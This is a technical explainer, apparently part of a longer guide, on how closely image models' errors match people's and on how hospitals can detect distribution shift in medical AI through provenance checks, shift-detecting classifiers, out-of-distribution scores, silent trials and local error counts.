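In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos and colleagues found little sign by 2020 that networks' errors were becoming more like people's. On pictures with conflicting shape and texture, error consistency was 0.331 between people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, slightly lower than the 0.080 for the older AlexNet. The networks agreed far more with each other, and two with quite different designs reached 0.793 on line drawings. Among the sixteen standard networks in the study, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were closer to people on silhouettes, but not on line drawings or conflict pictures.

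A year later, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* compared 52 models with people on 17 datasets. On five of them, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred pictures, more accurate models also made more human-like errors, and models with more training data came closest to people. On the other twelve, where the models were more accurate than people, the gap between human and model errors remained large, and better models did not narrow it. When Klein and colleagues added confidence intervals to these results, the gap between people and models was still clear, but many differences between individual models were not.

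*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) is the most recent comparison. It tested 45 models, including commercial models from 2025 and 2026, on 80 black silhouettes and compared their errors with those of ten people from an earlier study. The table shows some of the results.

| | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
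| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.2% | 0.471 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.389 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.329 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.319 |

Four models reached the average agreement between people, so Xu and colleagues' finding that no model comes close does not hold for every newer model and every kind of picture. The 31 models they tested did not include these four, and their list of distortions does not include silhouettes.

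The scores in the table also don't rise steadily towards the human level. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 scored lower than Opus 4.6, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored lower than Sonnet 4.6. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than people, 30 scored below the human level of agreement. Sonnet 5 scored about the same as ResNet-50, at 0.315, although Athreya and Malladi had to add a simple classifier to read ResNet-50's answers from its internal features.

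Much of the ranking could be chance, because it is based on only 80 pictures and Klein and colleagues recommend more than ten times as many trials. Silhouettes are also one of the five kinds of picture on which better models had already moved closer to people by 2021. The results would be more surprising on one of the other twelve kinds.

People also differed widely from one another. Error consistency between two people ranged from 0.150 to 0.812, so some pairs of people agreed less with each other than most of the models agreed with the group. One user may anticipate a model's errors much better than another, so testers have reason to look at individual users as well as the average.

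Agreement with people on silhouettes is also a poor guide to agreement on other tasks. Athreya and Malladi tested the same models on three more tasks, such as choosing the odd one out of three colours or three objects. The models' rankings on the four tasks were only weakly to moderately correlated (0.15 to 0.62). *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* used a different measure of similarity and found that networks trained on richer data agreed less with recordings from monkeys' brains. More training data has brought some models' errors closer to people's on some pictures, but a tester cannot assume the same for the inputs a particular group of users will see.

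## What to check instead of how an input looks

If an input's appearance is a poor guide to whether the model will get it wrong, users need other information. The easiest to get is a record of where the input came from. Running statistical tests on batches of inputs, or a program that scores each input separately, takes more work. Collecting local cases with known right answers takes the most work, but it is the only one of these checks that measures the model's error rate.

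### Where the input came from

An input's *provenance* is its origin: the device and software that produced it, the place, the date, and the people it came from. A provenance check compares these facts with those of the training data. The check does not depend on how the input looks, so it can catch changes that people miss. For example, an X-ray file usually records the make of the machine, which means a program can detect a new make even when radiologists see no difference in the image.

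*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) gives hospitals a checklist of changes in technology, in patients and settings, and in people's behaviour. The table shows some of the cases from the paper's supplement.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| A hospital switched its data-management software | A model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly got worse, because the new software recorded the same measurements slightly differently |
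| US insurers moved to a new system of diagnostic codes | The frequency of one in six diagnostic categories changed at once by more than 20 percent |
| A model for rheumatoid arthritis moved from a university hospital to a public one | Its AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.74 |
| Clinicians marked skin lesions with a pen | The specificity of a melanoma network (the share of harmless lesions it cleared) differed by up to 40 percent |

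Only the pen marks are visible in the input, and a clinician who has just drawn them will not find them strange. Knowing the cause can also help fix the problem. In the software case, once the researchers had traced the problem to the switch, they changed how the data entered the model, which then worked with both programs.

A provenance check can also miss important changes. In April 2020, the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a widely used model that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, because it was raising false alarms. COVID-19 had changed the patients and what a fever was likely to mean, although the hospital was the same and a fever looked the same in the records. The checklist therefore includes new diseases and treatments as well as new equipment.

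No one person is likely to hear of all these changes. Finlayson and colleagues want a hospital committee to track new devices and software, and clinicians to report changes in their practice, such as a new template for notes. They also ask clinicians to report when a model's predictions disagree with their judgement, though this works only for errors a clinician can recognise.

For a medical product, the manufacturer's statement of intended use is a good place to start the comparison. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reports that developers have to train medical AI on data that reflect the population it is meant for. But a match with that statement is weak evidence that the product will work locally. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration notes that developers test many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, and that these tests aren't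 designed to predict how a device will behave as patients, equipment and clinical practice change.

Much of the official advice on monitoring is still provisional. The FDA's request was for discussion only, and the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published its *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) as a draft. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that guidance on AI is among the FDA's priorities for fiscal year 2027.

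Sometimes a model does worse on new inputs even though they come from nearly the same source. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) describes a COVID-19 model at the University of Chicago whose AUC was 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another from the same institution. The researchers compared the patients' age and sex, vaccination, severity of illness, imaging equipment and dates, and none of these explained the drop.

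They then retrained the model 200 times on different random samples of the original training patients. The average AUC was 0.71 on the first test set and 0.66 on the second. This suggests that the original 0.76 was partly luck, which would account for nearly half of the gap. The rest is still unexplained, and a provenance check would have given the hospital little warning of it.

### Testing whether a batch has changed

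A tester who has a few hundred new inputs can look for differences that nobody thought to record. One way is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones:

1. Take equal numbers of old and new inputs, and label them "old" and "new". The right answers to the model's own task are not needed.
2. Train a classifier on half of them. Keep all images of one patient in the same half, or the classifier may recognise the patient.
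3. Test it on the other half. If the two batches come from the same distribution, it should be right about 50 percent of the time.

A classifier that guesses has less than a 1 in 100 chance of scoring 56 percent or higher on 400 test inputs. A score that high is therefore good evidence of a distribution shift. The tester should first rule out a trivial shift, such as a new file format that the model never receives.

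*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* simulated shifts with 186,266 retinal images from several hospitals and concluded that effective tools exist for detecting clinically relevant shifts. It still recommends a trial on shifts that a real product has encountered. It adds that an outside auditor may find such tests harder to run than the manufacturer would, because they require technical knowledge of the product.

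A detectable shift does not have to harm the model. The network that identified an X-ray's hospital almost perfectly showed that the hospitals' images differed, but not that the pneumonia model would fail. Let e(x) be the probability that the model is wrong on input x, and let w(x) = P_new(x) / P_train(x) be how much more common that input has become. If the right answers stay the same and every new input was at least possible before, then:

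new error rate − old error rate = covariance of w(x) and e(x) over the old inputs

The error rate rises only if the model does worse on the inputs that have become more common. Suppose 20 percent of a hospital's X-rays used to come from portable machines, and now 40 percent do. A classifier that calls every portable image "new" and every other image "old" is right 60 percent of the time, so the test will easily detect the shift. If the model errs on 10 percent of portable images and 5 percent of the others, its error rate rises from 6 to 7 percent. If it errs on 5 percent of both, its error rate stays at 5 percent.

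The same classifier can help predict the harm. If it gives an input a probability c of being new, w is roughly c / (1 − c). The tester can weight each old case with a known answer by w and recalculate the error rate. This method fails if the classifier is nearly perfect, because then hardly any old cases resemble the new ones.

A clean result also doesn't show that the model is safe. The classifier compares only inputs, so it will miss a case in which the same input now calls for a different answer, as happened with fevers in 2020. Ji, Alaa and Sontag's *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* avoids this problem by defining a prediction task as changed if a model built on historical data is no longer the best one for it. But testing for that requires outcomes, which may arrive months later. Until then, a hospital can at least watch the model's outputs, since a sudden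 rise in alerts is visible without labels.

### Scoring one input at a time

An OOD detector scores each input separately, whereas a batch test doesn't show which input in the batch is the problem. Three common scores use the model's confidence, the input's distance from the training data in the model's internal features, or the input's estimated probability.

A *confidence* score is the highest probability that the model gives to any of its labels:

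s(x) = max over k of p(label k | x)

The detector flags the input if this number is low. Li and colleagues object in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the number measures whether the model is unsure which label to choose, not whether the input came from a different distribution. A network trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other if it has a feature that separates cats from dogs.

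The mismatch occurs in both directions. Many ordinary, in-distribution ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a network is unsure which one to name. When Li and colleagues compared such photographs with pictures of new kinds of object, confidence-type scores reached an AUC of only about 0.6. Scores were no better than chance at separating pictures of striped textures, which were OOD, from familiar photographs. The researchers also trained a model on the language dataset MNLI, where it was right 96.3 percent of the time. A threshold that accepted 95 percent of MNLI pairs also accepted more than 92 percent of the examples from each of two other datasets.

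A *feature-distance* score measures how far the input's internal features e(x) are from those of the training classes. The Mahalanobis distance, a common choice, allows for the fact that some features normally vary more than others:

d(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

Here μ_c is the average feature vector of class c, and Σ describes the usual spread. This score fails if the network never learned a feature that separates the new inputs from the old, as with the dogs it placed among the cats.

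Detection can also fail when the network did learn such a feature, because thousands of irrelevant features hide it. Li and colleagues used examples of the OOD pictures to select the most useful directions among the features, which raised the AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one set of OOD pictures made detection worse on others, so a tester can't choose them in advance without knowing what kind of OOD pictures to expect.

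Larger models reduce these problems slowly. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier directly on the features of familiar and unfamiliar pictures to estimate the best that any detector using those features could do. On the hardest set, the classifier fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUC even with features from the largest DINOv2 model, and ordinary detectors did worse.

### Why a probable input can still be foreign

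A *generative model* learns to estimate the probability density p(x) of whole inputs. Several groups, including Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), found that such models can give foreign images a higher density than images like those they were trained on, even though estimating p(x) seems closer to the definition of OOD.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a picture consists of 3,072 numbers, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0, for mid-grey, and standard deviation 1. Up to a constant, its log density is:

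log p(x) = −½ × (sum of the squared values)

For a typical picture, the squares add up to about 3,072, so the log density is about −1,536. For a completely grey picture, it is 0, the highest possible value. Yet the distribution would almost never produce a grey picture, because vastly more of the possible pictures are noisy. Real images are not independent noise, but an image with high density can still be atypical.

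A better generative model does not necessarily detect foreign inputs better. Li and colleagues give an example in which each input is a single number. Familiar inputs have mean 0, foreign ones have mean 2, and both have standard deviation 1. A model that fits the familiar inputs exactly flags numbers far from 0 in either direction, and its AUC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model whose mean lies far below 0 ranks larger numbers as stranger, and its AUC is 0.92. It does better only because the foreign numbers happen to be large. Choosing between the two models requires information about the foreign inputs, which p(x) does not contain.

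### Detectors have their own mismatch with the model's errors

*ImageNet-OOD* tested detectors on 31,807 photographs of objects outside the 1,000 ImageNet categories, chosen to resemble ImageNet photographs in other ways. Most detectors reacted more to a change of form than to a new kind of object.

In one example, a network labelled a photograph of an ostrich correctly with almost complete confidence, and every detector rated the photograph as more familiar than at least 99 percent of the new objects. When the researchers zoomed in on the ostrich, the network was still correct and 98 percent confident, but two of the detectors rated the picture as more familiar than only about 61 percent of the new objects.

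The table gives average AUCs for 13 networks. "Redrawn objects" are paintings, cartoons and similar pictures of things in the ImageNet categories. The last two columns show how well each score separated the network's errors from its correct answers, counting every answer about a new kind of object as an error.

| Score | New objects vs ordinary photographs | New objects vs redrawn objects | Errors, with ordinary photographs | Errors, with redrawn objects |
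|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.798 | 0.480 | 0.869 | 0.761 |
| ViM (features and outputs) | 0.798 | 0.359 | 0.825 | 0.671 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.648 | 0.378 | 0.659 | 0.584 |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 0.593 | 0.369 | 0.550 | 0.527 |

All the values in the second column are below 0.5, so the detectors tended to rate a drawing of a familiar object as stranger than a photograph of an unfamiliar one. ViM and two other recent detectors still rated the drawings as stranger when the researchers compared drawings and photographs at similar distances from the training pictures, measured with a separate network, so distance probably doesn't fully explain the result.

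Detectors were also run on networks with random, untrained weights. Such a network has no training distribution, so the AUC should be close to 0.5. The detectors still tended to flag blurred pictures and accept noisy ones, so part of their output doesn't depend on what a model has learned.

Plain confidence was the best score for catching errors in every comparison in the study, which is a reason to try it before a more elaborate detector. It is still far from reliable. In Li and colleagues' tests of 14 networks, confidence-type scores missed more than 60 percent of OOD inputs on average when the threshold was set to accept 95 percent of familiar ones.

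Suppose a detector with those rates screened the 1,000 invented cases from the previous section, of which 100 were OOD and 75 were likely to be errors. It would flag 40 of the OOD cases and 45 of the others. If flagged cases are no harder than the rest of their group, this would remove about 14 errors and 71 correct answers. For each correct answer lost, the detector would remove twice as many errors as the users did with their impressions, but about 61 errors would remain. A confidence score would probably do somewhat better, since models tend to be less confident when they are wrong.

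*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) recommends judging a detector by the model errors it catches, and testing it separately on each kind of input that could cause trouble. The test inputs should also differ from those used to set the threshold. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2019), Shafaei, Schmidt and Little tuned detectors on one set of outliers and tested them on another. The detectors did worse than in the usual test, where both sets come from the same source. These detectors are old, but the reason for the drop still applies, because developers can't tune a detector on inputs they don't foresee.

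Training the model itself on examples of strange inputs can make it less accurate on altered versions of familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a small network to give low-confidence answers on a collection of outlier pictures. It got better at flagging most new kinds of object, but its accuracy on altered pictures of familiar objects fell by more than 10 percent. A hospital that wants a model to handle images from a new scanner could therefore be worse off with one trained this way.

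### Counting errors on local cases

None of these checks can replace running the model on local inputs and comparing its answers with the correct ones. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, cites a survey of 86 radiology algorithms in which 81 percent were less accurate on external data, and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in AUC. The size of the loss varies too much to guess for a particular model. In a 2019 skin-lesion competition described in *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, the best algorithm's accuracy, averaged over the diagnoses, fell from 82.0 to 58.8 percent on images chosen to reflect clinical variety.

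The hospital can run the model silently, without showing its answers to anyone who treats patients or decides which answers are correct. Finlayson and colleagues suggest this for a new clinical setting, and *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a bridge between the laboratory and the bedside. Running the model silently protects patients from an untested model. It also protects the test from bias, because a radiologist who has seen the model's answer may agree with it too readily, which would make the model look better than it is.

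The number of cases needed depends mainly on how many patients have the disease. Suppose 5 percent of X-rays show pneumonia and the model probably catches about 90 percent of them. Putting 90 percent into the earlier sample-size formula gives the number of pneumonia cases in the first two rows.

| Aim | Pneumonia cases | All X-rays at a 5 percent disease rate |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the share caught to within 10 points | 35 | 700 |
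| Estimate the share caught to within 5 points | 139 | 2,780 |
| Show that the model misses fewer than 2 percent, if the test finds no misses | 150 | 3,000 |

The last row uses the "rule of three". If a model misses none of n cases, its true miss rate is probably below 3/n, because a model with a higher rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of missing none of them. A hospital can save work by searching its records for extra pneumonia cases, as long as it measures false alarms on a separate random sample. It needs enough cases from each machine and patient group it wants to judge separately.

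Summary scores can mislead when the disease rate changes. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* reports that a model's F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, fell from 0.831 on an internal test to 0.653 at a general hospital. Abnormal X-rays made up 48.4 percent of the training data and 27.9 percent of the hospital's images. If the internal test had the same share of abnormal X-rays as the training data, and the model correctly classified 83.6 percent of abnormal images and 83.6 percent of normal ones in both places, F1 would still fall to about 0.74. So the lower disease rate could explain about half of the drop.

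Many of the abnormal X-rays that the model missed showed broken ribs or collarbones, and only 0.46 percent of the training examples had that label. A radiologist would not find such a fracture strange. Reading the individual errors gave the hospital a specific warning for its users, which no overall score could have provided.

### Can an explanation replace these tests?

Many products come with explanations, such as a heat map of the parts of an image that influenced the answer, but looking at a few of these does not establish that the model uses the right features. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) tested explanations on models they had deliberately trained to rely on an artefact. The explanations were ineffective at revealing this when the user did not know which artefact to look for, particularly when it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some explanations also indicated an artefact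 that the model did not use.

A heat map shows which part of an image influenced the model's output, but usually not which feature in that part did. If the map highlights the lungs, the model may have responded to signs of pneumonia or to the grain of a particular scanner, since both appear there. A map that highlights the corner of an X-ray is more useful, because it gives the tester a feature to edit.

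### What to tell users

Some visible oddities are good reasons to distrust a model's answer. The most important case is when the correct answer is not one the model can give, such as a skin disease that is not on its list of diagnoses. Users should also not rely on the answer if the picture leaves out something the model needs, such as the edge of a lung, or if someone has added something that was not in the tested images, such as pen marks. A better picture may fix these last two problems, but it can't add a diagnosis to the model's list.

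If the local test included grainy pictures from a particular camera and the model did well on them, users can accept its answers on such pictures even if they can hardly make out the object themselves. The instructions should name the camera, because the model may still fail on other kinds of grain.

Users also need to ask about changes that leave no visible trace:

- Has the hospital changed the machine, its settings or the software that processes the images since the last local test?
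- Has the model changed? Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a manufacturer can make some changes to an approved device under a plan agreed in advance, without a new application for each. Users should therefore know the version number, and which version the hospital tested.
- Does the product use another company's model? According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an FDA discussion paper raises the possibility that monitoring may have to cover the underlying foundation model as well as the manufacturer's own.
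- Are the patients different, for example because the hospital has taken over a rural clinic?
- Have colleagues changed how they order tests, record diagnoses or treat the disease?

If the answer to any of these is yes, the hospital should repeat the local test, starting with the inputs the change affects. Until then, it can tell users which inputs it has not tested. An invented notice might read: "Radiology tested version 4.2 in March on 900 X-rays from the two fixed machines. The model missed 11 of 140 pneumonia cases and raised 90 false alarms. Nobody has tested it on X-rays from the portable machine that arrived in June, so a second radiologist reads those images."
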